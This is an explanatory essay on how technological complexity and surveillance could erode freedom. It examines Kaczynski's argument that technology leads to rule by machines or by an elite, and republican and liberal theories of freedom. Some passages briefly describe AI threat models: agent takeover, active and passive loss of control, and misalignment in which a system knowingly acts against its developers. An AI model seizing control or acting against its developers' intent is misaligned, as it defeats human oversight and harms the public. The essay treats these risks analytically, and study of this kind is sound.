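# Loss of freedom through complexity and surveillance under advanced technology

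## The argument that technology leads either to rule by machines or to rule by a few

Political philosophy and, more recently, the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have considered two fears about losing freedom through technology. The first is that technical and economic systems will grow so complicated that people can no longer steer them and have to live as the systems require. The second is that a small group will use technology to watch and rule everybody else, with little prospect that anyone will remove it from power. Neither fear depends on AI, but AI strengthens both because it could make the decisions that people find too hard and do the surveillance that once required many informers.

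The best-known argument that technology leads either to rule by machines or to rule by a few comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley who carried out 16 bomb attacks in the United States between 1978 and 1995. He killed three people and injured 23 more by most counts, or 24 by the FBI's. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* lists the dead as Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store, Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, a timber lobbyist. In 1995 Kaczynski sent two newspapers a long essay under the pen name "FC" and threatened to kill again unless one of them printed it. The Washington Post published the essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), that September on the advice of the Attorney General and the director of the FBI. Writers who condemn him still discuss paragraphs 171 to 174 because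 the reasoning in them doesn't depend on his violence or his wish to destroy industrial society.

### The two cases

In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building intelligent machines that do everything better than people do. Machines would then do all the work, he argues, and people would either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control over them.

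He declines to guess how the machines would behave if people gave up control of them. He expects people to drift into dependence on the machines, rather than hand over power deliberately or have it seized. As problems get more complex and machines more intelligent, people let the machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running become too hard for any human to make intelligently. People could still turn the machines off, but they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

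If people keep control, the average man may still run his own car and personal computer, but a "tiny elite" runs the large systems. Kaczynski thinks this is already so, and expects two changes. Better techniques give the elite more control over the masses, and machines leave the elite with no need for the masses' work. What happens next depends on who the elite are. Ruthless rulers may exterminate everyone else. Humane ones may use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest die out. Soft-hearted ones may look after everybody, see that each person has a wholesome hobby, and send the dissatisfied for "treatment". These last subjects may be happy, he writes, but they will have the status of domestic animals. (Whether contented people can be unfree depends on what freedom means.)

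Kaczynski mentions surveillance before those four paragraphs, in paragraph 163, where he lists it with physical coercion and with psychological and biological tools for manipulating people. The word does not appear in the four paragraphs, and he focused more on how rulers might alter people than on how they might watch them. But a ruler has to find dissatisfied people before treating them, so surveillance matters more to his argument than the space he gave it suggests.

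### The argument in steps

Stated as premises, the reasoning runs like this:

1. (Both routes) Computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can.
2. (Both routes) Machines therefore do all the work, and nobody needs human effort.
3. (Both routes) Either people let the machines make their own decisions, or some people keep control of the machines.
4. (Complexity route) As society's problems grow more complex, people hand over more and more decisions, because machines decide better.
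5. (Complexity route) Eventually no human can competently make the decisions that keep the system running.
6. (Complexity route) By then people depend on the system too much to switch it off, so the machines are in effective control.
7. (Surveillance route) If people do keep control, only a tiny elite controls the large systems.
8. (Surveillance route) Improved techniques, surveillance among them, let the elite control everyone else more closely than before.
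9. (Surveillance route) Since nobody needs human work, the elite can neglect or remove everyone else at no cost to itself.
10. (Conclusion) On either route, most people lose control over how they live.

The argument depends heavily on premise 7, but Kaczynski gives it almost no support. He moves from "humans keep control" to "a few humans keep control" by remarking that a few have control today. An elected legislature with real power over the large systems would also be a form of human control, and he gives no reason here why it could not last.

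Premise 5 is also weaker than it looks. A patient who could never perform an operation can still choose the surgeon, ask for a second opinion and sue. To get from "people cannot make these decisions" to "machines are in control", Kaczynski must also show that people would lose the ability to judge the results and replace the decision-maker. Premise 6, on dependence, fills part of this gap, but only where no rival system is ready to take over.

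The historical record partly contradicts premise 2. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who reprinted paragraphs 172 to 174 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), pointed out that 12 million Americans had jobs in 1870, about a third of the civilian population, and 126 million in 1998, about two thirds. Automation had created more and better jobs than it destroyed. But those machines did only some things better than people, whereas under premise 1 machines do everything better. Kurzweil himself argued that once the skills required exceed any human's ability, people would have to merge with their technology to keep up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

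### Kurzweil's and Joy's responses

The imaginary reader with whom Kurzweil converses in his book objected to his quoting Kaczynski, on the grounds that a confessed murderer discredits the cause he speaks for. Kurzweil replied that Kaczynski's tactics deserved condemnation and punishment, but that many aspects of the argument were reasonable, and that he was surprised how much of the manifesto he agreed with. He thought people already depended on machines as Kaczynski had predicted, although the machines were not yet as intelligent. If every computer had stopped in 1960, few people would have noticed, but by 1999 electricity, transport, telephones and banking would have failed.

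Kurzweil also accepted Kaczynski's claim that modern technology forms one system, so that nobody can discard the bad parts and keep the good. Unlike Kaczynski, he believed the gains were worth the risk, though he admitted that he could not easily demonstrate it. He also thought a return to nature was impossible, because there was too little nature left and too many people.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in Kurzweil's book and quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He had more reason than most not to, because one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called the attacks murderous and criminally insane. But he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite, after the English weavers who smashed machines in the 1810s,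 did not answer his argument, and he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Asked about Kurzweil's prospect of merging with machines, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, and he was at peace with that. His answer offers no reassurance against Kaczynski's argument, because premise 4 relies on people getting used to changes gradually.

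The quotation drew more attention than its place in Joy's essay warranted. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) remarked that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on it, although Joy's main concern was technology that copies itself destructively. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that broad bans would drive the work underground. He preferred narrower limits backed by regulators and police use of "computer-assisted surveillance". He was therefore willing to protect society from one set of dangers by expanding a tool that the surveillance route relies on.

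### Complexity, surveillance and control

Complexity here means the number of interdependent parts in a system. The more there are, the harder it is to predict the system or to change one part alone. A warehouse of identical boxes has many parts but hardly any complexity. In a complex system, the parts react to one another, so a change in one place cascades to others. Joy gives the example of medicine's overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant and more dangerous bacteria.

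Surveillance means the systematic collection and analysis of information about people by someone who can use it to influence or punish them. An employer who logs every keystroke and reviews the logs before deciding on promotions is conducting surveillance, while a neighbour who happens to notice when the lights go on is not.

Control becomes more concentrated when rulers need the consent or cooperation of fewer people to make decisions that bind everyone. Premise 9, about the masses' work, is essentially a claim about this kind of concentration. Rulers who depend on farmers, clerks and soldiers have to keep enough of them willing to cooperate, but they would no longer have to if machines did those jobs.

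An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Software that runs a firm's purchasing, picks the suppliers and pays them is an agent, unlike software that drafts a reply for someone to send. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agents as a heightened risk because humans have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

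Agent takeover is the scenario in which AI agents with goals their operators did not intend seize control from humans. Kaczynski explicitly distinguished his rule by machines from this scenario, though readers often confuse the two. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. It also describes "active" loss of control, in which the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The complexity route is an example of the passive kind. Researchers have given most of their attention to the active kind, which includes agent takeover.

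### Accident, misuse and structure

The scenarios differ in who is to blame, and this affects what anyone could do about them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, noted that analysts usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is unethical use by a person, such as faking a video to disrupt politics. They added a third category, structure, for harm that arises because a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings.

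Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of structure is the European railway network before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped cause a war that few had wanted. In this account, nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved differently. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than which skier triggered the slide.

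By that test, the complexity route is structural. Suppose one manager refuses to let machines make her decisions. If the machines decide better, her firm falls behind those that delegate, and her successor starts delegating too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, gives a similar example in which competent and well-meaning people hand control to AI systems because they can't otherwise stay economically and militarily competitive. Kaczynski relied on convenience alone. Competition strengthens his premise 4 because it also puts pressure on people who would rather not delegate.

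The surveillance route to losing freedom depends on both structural conditions and individual choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count the erosion of privacy among structural harms, since AI makes data easier to collect, distribute and sell, though they allow that it can also be malicious. The falling cost of watching people and the falling need for their labour are structural too, because a new ruler would inherit both. But somebody still has to decide to punish dissenters or exterminate the unwanted, and Kaczynski's three kinds of elite produce three different worlds, so a single person's choices can matter enormously on this route.

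The later *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, handles this case badly. It divides accidents into mistakes, in which the AI system does not know that it is causing harm, and misalignment, in which it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Agent takeover belongs under misalignment. The paper defines misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A government that builds its own surveillance system and uses it as designed falls outside that definition, because the developer intends the harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave gaps, and a large part of the surveillance route falls into this gap.

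### Whether the cases exclude each other, and whether either is likely

Premise 3 is worded as a choice between two extremes, but most arrangements would fall somewhere between them. Kaczynski concedes in paragraph 176 that scenarios can mix. He also argues in paragraph 163 that even the few people with real power would have little freedom, because the system would regulate their behaviour too. A small group might rule everyone else through machines whose decisions it cannot understand, and so be ruled by those machines in practice.

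In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a present-day version of the dilemma. They argue that generally intelligent AI agents threaten catastrophe if their goals differ from ours, and that agents that do pursue our goals create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that some approaches in principle need not. If so, the dilemma is a problem of engineering and politics, and it may be possible to avoid both dangers.

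Kaczynski writes in paragraph 177 that his scenarios "seem to us most likely", but he gives no evidence for that ranking. He uses "overwhelmingly probable" only for a milder forecast, that people will depend more on large organisations and that technology will shape their minds and bodies more. The complexity route becomes likely only if people who delegate decisions also lose the ability to judge and reverse them. The surveillance route becomes likely only if watching people suppresses resistance in practice and rulers stop needing the cooperation of those they rule.

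## What freedom means, and which kind each scenario removes

On one common definition of freedom, the contented subjects of Kaczynski's soft-hearted rulers may have lost very little of it.

### Non-interference, non-domination and self-government

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described "negative" liberty, or freedom from interference, as the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. Punishing a person's choices also reduces it, but mere inability doesn't. In Berlin's example, a man who can't jump ten feet into the air is no less free for it. Berlin also saw that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects plenty of this freedom, because it depends on how far a government interferes with people, not on who governs them.

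Republican philosophers, named for the Roman republic and not a modern party, think this leaves out the main complaint against despots. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person by having the power to interfere, more or less at will, in that person's basic liberties, such as speaking, associating or moving house. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks with the employer's permission, so in Pettit's view she lacks the freedom to speak. Freedom as non-domination requires that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with a person, whether or not anyone uses it.

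Critics reply that this makes everybody unfree, since a large enough group of strangers could always gang up on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) calls this the coalition problem. Pettit answers it by distinguishing power an agent already has from power some agent might acquire. By that distinction, a government that could build a surveillance network next year doesn't yet dominate anyone through it, though people have more reason to worry the likelier it is to build one. A government that has built the network may already dominate them, even if it has never used it.

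Self-government is people's share in making, contesting and reversing the decisions that bind them. Berlin treated the wish for it as distinct from the wish to be left alone, but just as deep and perhaps older. Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) describes collective self-government as the process of reducing people's subjection to social structures that poorly reflect their values. These structures mostly arise unintentionally, so people can lack self-government even if nobody took it from them.

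Pettit connects the last two notions because he thinks citizens can escape domination by the state only if they share control of it. Frank Lovett, another republican, argued in his earlier work that public and reliably enforced rules would be enough to prevent domination, even if the people under them had no vote. If Lovett was right, a population could be free from domination without governing itself.

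### Whether an option is real

A legal right to refuse something is of little use if refusing would ruin you. Exit cost is what a person gives up by refusing a technology or leaving a system. Lovett used the idea to explain why some bosses have more power than others. A worker who can easily find an equally good job depends little on her current employer. Someone who refuses a supermarket loyalty card loses a few discounts, so most people really can refuse one, but refusing to have a bank account means giving up far more.

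A person can easily leave a supplier and still be unable to leave the system. Someone can switch phone brands with little trouble, for example, but may find it very hard to give up phones altogether. In *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (2023), Alexander Bryan makes a related point about work. He argues that having reasonable alternatives in the labour market doesn't by itself free a worker from structural domination, since dependence can also arise in production.

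### Four test cases

The table applies the three notions to four people or groups. "Loss" means that the case reduces that kind of freedom.

| Case | Non-interference | Non-domination | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slave whose kind master never interferes | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| A citizen whom the state records everywhere but never punishes | No loss | Loss, if nobody outside can check how the state uses the recordings | Loss, if citizens cannot end the recording |
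| A person who may legally refuse a smartphone but then cannot bank or travel | Disputed | Loss if some agent can cut the person off at will; otherwise disputed | Loss, if the public has no say over the requirement |
| A rich population whose institutions no longer respond to it | No loss | Loss if somebody controls the institutions; otherwise disputed | Loss |

The slave does as he likes all day, so nobody is interfering with him. But he can do so only while his master allows it, which republicans consider the essence of slavery. He also has no part in making the laws that let his master sell him. If his master freed him but the state still denied him a vote, he would escape his master's domination without gaining self-government.

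Defenders of non-interference can narrow this gap by counting the risk of wrongful interference, as well as interference itself, against a person's liberty, as Lazar does. On this view, the slave loses some liberty because his master might die, go bankrupt or change his mind. Pettit would still object that the loss shouldn't shrink as the master's good character becomes more certain.

The recorded citizen is in a similar position, except that she can have either non-domination or self-government without the other. Suppose a majority votes to record one religious minority everywhere. Members of the minority keep a share in self-government, because they voted too and may campaign to repeal the law, but they may still live under officials who can single them out. Conversely, an unelected ruler might let independent judges strictly limit what his officials do with recordings. This would reduce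 domination on Lovett's earlier view while giving the public no say.

The smartphone case is the hardest to fit Berlin's account of freedom. He wrote that coercion implies deliberate interference, and nobody set out to obstruct the person without a phone. Her bank closed its branches and the railway dropped paper tickets to save money. But Berlin also allowed that a man too poor to buy bread, though no law forbids it, could reasonably call himself unfree if he believed that other people's arrangements had made him poor. He judged oppression by the part others play, "with or without the intention". By that wider test, a person without a phone has lost freedom to the extent that human arrangements, rather than her own incapacity, keep her off the train.

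No single agent dominates her merely because many firms made the same decision. That can change if she gives in and buys the phone, since one company may then be able to lock her out of her bank and her train tickets together. A high exit cost has pushed her into dependence on an identifiable firm. She has also lost some self-government if nobody ever put the requirement to the public, though less if a legislature could still order banks to keep their counters open. (How technologies become obligatory is a matter for the next section.)

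The rich population resembles the subjects of Berlin's liberal-minded despot. Its members can travel freely and buy and say what they please, but their wishes don't affect what the institutions do. Elections alone would not show otherwise, because people can have equal votes and hardly any influence. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit's paper answers, defines formally equal influence as each vote having the same chance of deciding the outcome, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Kolodny admits that this assumption is unrealistic and that a gerrymandered system could pass the test.

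If officials run the unresponsive institutions as they please, they dominate the population even if they treat it well. The historian Quentin Skinner finds this view in the older ideal of a free state. According to a review of his history of liberty in The Nation (2025), that ideal rejects even a beneficial despotism. But perhaps nobody runs the institutions, and each only responds to the others. The concept of freedom as non-domination then clearly applies only if domination can exist without a dominator.

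### Why unused surveillance may reduce freedom

People who defend surveillance often say that those with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Skinner, in an interview quoted in *Nothing to hide so nothing to fear?*, answered that this "simply points to the complacency of the liberal view of freedom". In steps, the republican argument is:

1. A watcher who collects and can search information about people gains power to interfere with their choices.
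2. The people watched cannot check how the watcher uses that power.
3. Unchecked power to interfere with people's basic liberties is domination, even if nobody uses it.
4. The watcher therefore dominates the people watched, even if it never acts on what it knows.

Step 1 applies only to watchers who can act on the information. A recluse who photographs every passer-by but can do nothing with the pictures gains very little power. An employer, a police force or a blackmailer with the same pictures gains much more, because each can penalize people for doing things they want to do.

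Pettit holds that an agent can dominate people without their knowing it, and that someone who learns of the power years later discovers a past loss of freedom. Whoever controls a secret archive could therefore dominate a whole country without changing anyone's behaviour. Studies of how people behave under observation, which a later section covers, measure a further harm. Kolodny, who holds a rival theory, objects mainly to subordination, meaning that one person stands beneath another in a social hierarchy. As Pettit reads him, subordination requires the people involved to register the difference in power, so people who never heard of the archive would not be subordinated to those who control it.

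Lazar rejects the republican ideal for other reasons. He thinks that nobody could eliminate every possibility of domination, that trying to would be undesirable, and that the ideal lumps several concerns together. He prefers to consider separately the risk of wrongful interference, whether people relate as equals, and collective self-determination. Unused surveillance still raises all three concerns, because a watcher's power makes wrongful interference possible, sets the watcher above the watched, and leaves the watched with less control over their common life. In practice, Lazar and Pettit differ over a watcher everyone has good reason to trust. Lazar thinks such a watcher reduces liberty only a little, whereas Pettit thinks the watcher still dominates until someone else can restrain it.

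### Lawful surveillance and control of the checks

Step 2 is open to challenge. A detective can't interfere with suspects at will if she needs a judge's warrant for each wiretap, must disclose the recordings at trial and can lose her job for misusing them. Pettit accepts that the state has to interfere with people, since every law does so, and asks what would stop its power from being arbitrary. He wants citizens to be able to leave the country, the law to treat like cases alike, and the public to be able to choose and contest those in power, including through courts, the press and street protests.

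He adds a "tough-luck" test. People who lose from a decision, such as the neighbours of a new prison, should have good reason to think they were just unlucky and the decision did not depend on official hostility. Surveillance would pass this test if residents of a heavily filmed district could reasonably believe that a fair procedure would have put the cameras there anyway.

Some surveillance therefore passes this test, but an agency's own code of conduct would not be enough, because Pettit has long insisted that the restraint must come from outside the powerful. Legality may not be enough either. Lovett once accepted that apartheid might have ceased to dominate, while remaining oppressive, if it had followed strict and public rules. His critics point out that a ruling group can bind each of its officials with rules and still write all the rules alone. A surveillance law that no official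 ever breaks could still be one that a ruling group wrote alone.

Thomas Simpson and Kolodny argue that any body strong enough to restrain the state is itself an unchecked power over individuals. If the people as a whole can restrain the state, they can also let it act against someone they dislike. Pettit replies that the people are more like drivers than like a government. Drivers avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no common plan for attacking cyclists and no means of making one. Citizens likewise have standing plans for voting, protesting and going to court, but no procedure by which they could all decide to persecute a particular person.

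The reply works reasonably well against the charge that democracy must dominate individuals. It is less reassuring about surveillance, because the plans depend on people whom the watcher can also watch. Voters rely on journalists to learn what an agency does, and journalists rely on sources inside it. If the agency can identify those sources, the legal right to contest its conduct may survive, but few people may dare to use it. Pettit himself observes that a despot's subjects keep him in power by paying taxes and obeying his laws, but they can't just stop, because they have no plan under which each could expect the others to stop too. A watcher who can detect such plans early has a way to prevent them from taking hold.

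The political theorists Hoye and Monaghan similarly argue in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* that the power to watch has outgrown the institutions republicans traditionally relied on. They propose stronger privacy and a new counter-power to check surveillance. The counter-power raises Simpson's question again, since somebody would have to check the new body. Dividing power among several bodies that can restrain one another partly answers it, but only while none of them can read all the others' messages.

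### Whether domination needs a dominator

Unlike surveillance, complexity may take away people's freedom without anyone being to blame. Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, whether individuals, organised bodies or groups ready to act together. In their view, laws, markets and customs give some people power over others but don't dominate anyone themselves.

Their opponents think this misses a kind of unfreedom. Nineteenth-century American labour republicans argued that workers who owned no land or tools could not produce anything without submitting to a master. A worker could turn down any particular boss but still had to work for one. Before she chose, no particular person dominated her, but she already had no way to avoid being dominated. Someone who has to buy a smartphone from one of a handful of firms has much the same complaint.

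William Clare Roberts finds a more radical version in Marx. On this reading, market forces subject everyone's judgement to the need for profit. A producer who chooses to make something less profitable soon loses out to competitors who don't. The manager who has to let machines make her decisions because rival firms do is in a very similar position. She may own the firm, and nobody gives her orders, but she can't act on her own judgement and stay in business.

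Other structural theorists would be less ready to call her dominated. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan connect domination with unequal standing, as under Jim Crow, where countless ordinary people maintained a racial hierarchy without any central plan. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that Gädeke's version escapes some of Kolodny's objections to republicanism, including the objection that it finds domination everywhere. But her version makes the complexity argument harder to support, because a system so tangled that it constrains rich and poor alike would frustrate everyone without giving anyone a lower standing than anyone else. An account based on unequal standing would have trouble calling that domination, though Roberts's Marx could.

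Pettit can explain part of the complexity route without structural domination. He discusses people whose hard-earned skills become worthless because of a new technology. Nobody wronged them, but they have a complaint against the state if it could put things right and doesn't. This answer is attractive because it gives people a claim to help without requiring them to show that someone is to blame for the harm. But it assumes that somebody can still put things right. In the extreme form of the complexity route, no government understands the system well enough to change it safely, so people have nobody to complain to. The plainest description of that loss is a loss of self-government, which doesn't require a dominator.

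Lazar's work suggests that people may be too quick to call a system ownerless. He studies what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the computer systems through which people deal with one another, such as search engines, online marketplaces and social networks. Like a language or a market, they shape what millions of people can do. But a company can change its algorithm at will, which nobody can do with a language. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, could alter what Facebook's users saw. Lazar concludes that people can assign responsibility for this kind of power much more easily than for older social structures. The same may hold for the warehouse software that sets workloads and cuts the hours of slow workers. Workers may be unable to contest its decisions, but an employer chose the software and could replace it.

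He makes an exception for systems whose decisions their makers can't foresee or control. He argues that such a system itself exercises power, though it need not be morally responsible. His example is a language model trained on written principles that overlap, conflict and have no order of priority. The model does most of the interpreting, so it partly decides what its users may do with it.

Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of its surroundings. He applies this definition to people and organisations, but an autonomous AI system might meet it too. If so, an AI system with unchecked power over people's basic liberties could dominate them without a human ruler. However, Pettit also requires a dominator to be aware of its power, which would be hard to establish for a machine.

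### Why it matters that "most people" lose

Kaczynski's conclusion is about most people, and average freedom can rise even when most people lose some. Suppose freedom could be measured in units, and each of 100 people has ten. A new technology cuts 99 of them to five units and raises the last to 1,505. The average doubles to 20, but 99 people have lost half their freedom. Berlin quoted an old saying that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows, and concluded that the liberty of some must depend on the restraint of others.

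Surveillance can produce this pattern even when it does some good. Cameras that deter muggers may leave most people freer from interference, while the police use the same footage to harass a small group. Pettit's standard rules this out because it requires security to be both adequate and equal. He cites Cicero's view that liberty must be equal throughout to count as liberty.

The average influence people have over decisions is not a useful measure of self-government. If influence over a decision is divided into shares that add up to one, the average share among 100 people is one hundredth, whether they all have an equal say or one of them decides everything. In the surveillance scenario, the shares become concentrated among fewer people. In the complexity scenario, the shares may add up to less than one because part of the outcome depends on nobody's decision, in which case even the people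 at the top have less control than they appear to.

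## How complex systems narrow individual choice

When part of an outcome depends on nobody's decision, people can lose options that nobody meant to take from them. The person who may legally refuse a smartphone but then cannot bank or travel is one example. Some writers think that growing complexity does the same to everyone, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system with many interdependent parts works only if the people in it behave predictably.
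2. Organisations make behaviour predictable with rules and standard procedures, which leave less to each person's judgement.
3. Useful technologies become obligatory once society has arranged itself around them.
4. Nobody can change one part of the system alone, so people can't drop the rules and technologies they dislike and keep the rest.
5. (Conclusion) As systems grow more complex, people have less choice about how to live.

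### Rules and predictability

A railway timetable is useful only if drivers, signallers and track crews all keep to it. Kaczynski generalised from cases like this, writing that modern man is "strapped down by a network of rules and regulations". He thought any technologically advanced society would need one, even if its bureaucrats were modest. He argued that employees have to do as they are told or production would fall into chaos, and that junior officials have to follow rigid rules or people would complain that officials treated them inconsistently.

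The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a similar condition in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He feared that a mild, protective government would cover society with "a network of small complicated rules", which would rarely force people to act but would constantly hinder them from acting for themselves. But he traced this to equality and isolation, which left citizens with nobody to turn to except the central government. His account therefore supports premise 2 but not premise 1, since on his view rules could multiply even in a society with simple machinery.

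To measure the growth of rules, Daniel Katz, Corinna Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex societies and the growth of the law*, treated the federal statutes of the United States and Germany as networks of provisions linked by citations. Both bodies of law became much larger and more complex between 1994 and 2018, mainly because the welfare state expanded, along with the tax law that supports it.

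Such counts are poor evidence about freedom. A statute that creates a disability benefit adds pages without forbidding anything, while a one-line ban on leaving the country adds almost no text. Many provisions also apply to very few people. The links between provisions are more relevant, because a legislator who amends a heavily cited provision may change the effect of every provision that cites it. This is the difficulty premise 4 describes. Long, tangled laws may also burden people in a way the counts don't measure, since someone who can't follow the rules on her own benefits has to pay for advice or trust the official.

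The usual answer to premises 1 and 2 is that interdependence gives people more options than it takes away. A farmer who has to grow all her own food can't become a violinist, but in an economy of specialists she can, provided that millers, lorry drivers and shopkeepers keep to their schedules. Rules can also protect people. A benefits officer who has to follow them has less discretion, but applicants gain freedom as non-domination because they no longer depend on his mood.

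Kaczynski would reply that other people still set the limits within which the violinist chooses. He mentions a company that tried to give workers a sense of purpose by letting each of them assemble a whole catalogue instead of one section. He calls such efforts "no better than a joke" because employees never choose the goals they work towards. His criticism is fair for the catalogue workers, but less convincing for someone who can leave for another trade. People in a complex economy have more choice of occupation but often less choice about how to do the work, and Kaczynski doesn't show that the loss is bigger than the gain.

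He also points out that when a decision affects a million people, each has on average only a one-millionth share in making it. This follows from the number of people and not from their technology. The subjects of a large ancient empire had no bigger share. Technology matters here only because it makes more decisions affect distant people, as when pesticide used near a creek contaminates water hundreds of miles downstream. (Whether complexity also favours central control is a separate question.)

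### How an optional technology becomes obligatory

Kaczynski's best example is the car. When cars first appeared, they took nothing away from people who preferred to walk, and nobody had to buy one. Then cities spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops. Drivers took on licences, insurance, maintenance and monthly payments, while pedestrians had to wait at lights designed mainly for traffic. He concluded that a technology that people can at first accept or refuse "does not necessarily remain optional". He added that each advance looks desirable by itself, so people rarely resist one.

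A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone in a town rides the bus. Fewer passengers mean fewer services, so the bus is worth 10 times the share of people who ride it. For 45% of the people, a car is worth 12, and for the other 55% it is worth 6. At first the bus is worth 10 to everyone, so the 45% switch to cars and gain 2 each. The value of the bus then falls to 10 × 0.55 = 5.5, which is less than 6, so the others buy cars as well.

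| | Everyone rides the bus | 45% drive | Everyone drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 45% who like cars | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| The other 55% | 10 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Average | 10 | 8.4 | 8.7 |

Nobody forced anyone, and each person chose the better of the two options available at the time. Yet most people end up with 6 where they had 10, and the average falls to 8.7. Refusing a car has also become harder. Someone in the majority would have lost nothing by refusing one at the start but would lose 6 at the end, because a bus that nobody else rides is worth practically nothing.

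She can't reverse this alone, and neither can the whole 55%. If they all went back to the bus together, it would be worth 5.5 to them, which is still less than the car. They need the 45% to return too, and the 45% prefer their cars. A tax on cars worth slightly more than 2 would have prevented this by keeping everyone on the bus at the start, and nobody would have had to pay it. Once everyone drives, the same tax wouldn't persuade any single person to go back.

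The result depends on how many people prefer cars. The majority give up the bus only when fewer than 60% of people ride it, so if 39% had liked cars instead of 45%, the bus would have stayed at 6.1 and the rest would have kept riding. The model also measures how well off people are rather than how free they are. And it applies only where other people's adoption of a technology makes refusing it worse, which isn't the case with washing machines, since a neighbour's machine doesn't make it harder to wash clothes by hand.

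Kaczynski claimed that, unless the whole system collapses, people can give up a technology only for a more advanced one. Dutch cities are a possible counterexample. They gave much of their street space to cars after the Second World War, but from the 1970s they returned a good part of it to bicycles, an older technology.

### Whether people can change one part

Kaczynski uses medicine to illustrate premise 4. Advanced treatments depend on progress in chemistry, physics and computer science, and on equipment that only a rich industrial society can supply. People therefore can't keep advanced medicine while discarding the rest of the industrial system.

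The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had argued this at much greater length in *The Technological Society* (1954). His subject was "technique", by which he meant all the methods that people have rationally developed for efficiency in every field, including propaganda and office procedure as well as machines. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) applies the idea to fears of rogue AI and lists six characteristics of modern technique. Automatism means that once people have calculated which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to decide. Self-augmentation means that each solution creates problems that call for further techniques. By monism Ellul meant that all techniques form one whole, so people can't keep only the good uses. Techniques are also necessarily linked, since each creates a need for others. Universalism is their spread to every country and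 every part of life. The last characteristic, autonomy, results from the others and means that technique develops by its own standard of efficiency, no longer directed by economic, political or moral judgements.

The linking of techniques bears most directly on premise 4. In Ellul's account, more productive machines created a need for new commercial methods. Mass production and consumption then required people to move to cities, which needed planning, and mass amusement to make them bearable. He also thought that nobody could have had nuclear energy without the atomic bomb, because research had to produce the bomb first. Research did follow roughly that order, but many countries have since built nuclear power stations and no bombs, so people can adopt one technology without the other even when the two were developed together.

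Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, gave a general reason to expect separable parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. If a phone call interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts and then joins them, so an interruption costs him only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch in about one attempt in 23,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000), while Hora finishes a unit in about nine attempts out of ten (0.99 to the power of 10). Simon concluded that the complex systems around us will mostly consist of units with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. Where he is right, people can replace one unit and leave the others almost undisturbed.

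The units still have to fit together, and the standards that join them are hard to change. A driver can choose any make of car but not which side of the road to use. Still, people can sometimes change a standard together when none of them could change it alone. No Swede could safely have started driving on the right alone, but the whole country switched from left to right on one morning in September 1967. Premise 4 is much weaker where an institution lets everyone change at once.

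Ellul would have doubted that such institutions were in charge, because he believed that technical change drives politics and economics, not the other way round. *Technique and Control* objects that he played down the part of governments and businesses in shaping technology. For example, the Allies' need for accurate artillery calculations in the Second World War led to the early computer ENIAC. Sixteenth-century printers were in business for profit, and church, state and scholars all used the press for their own purposes.

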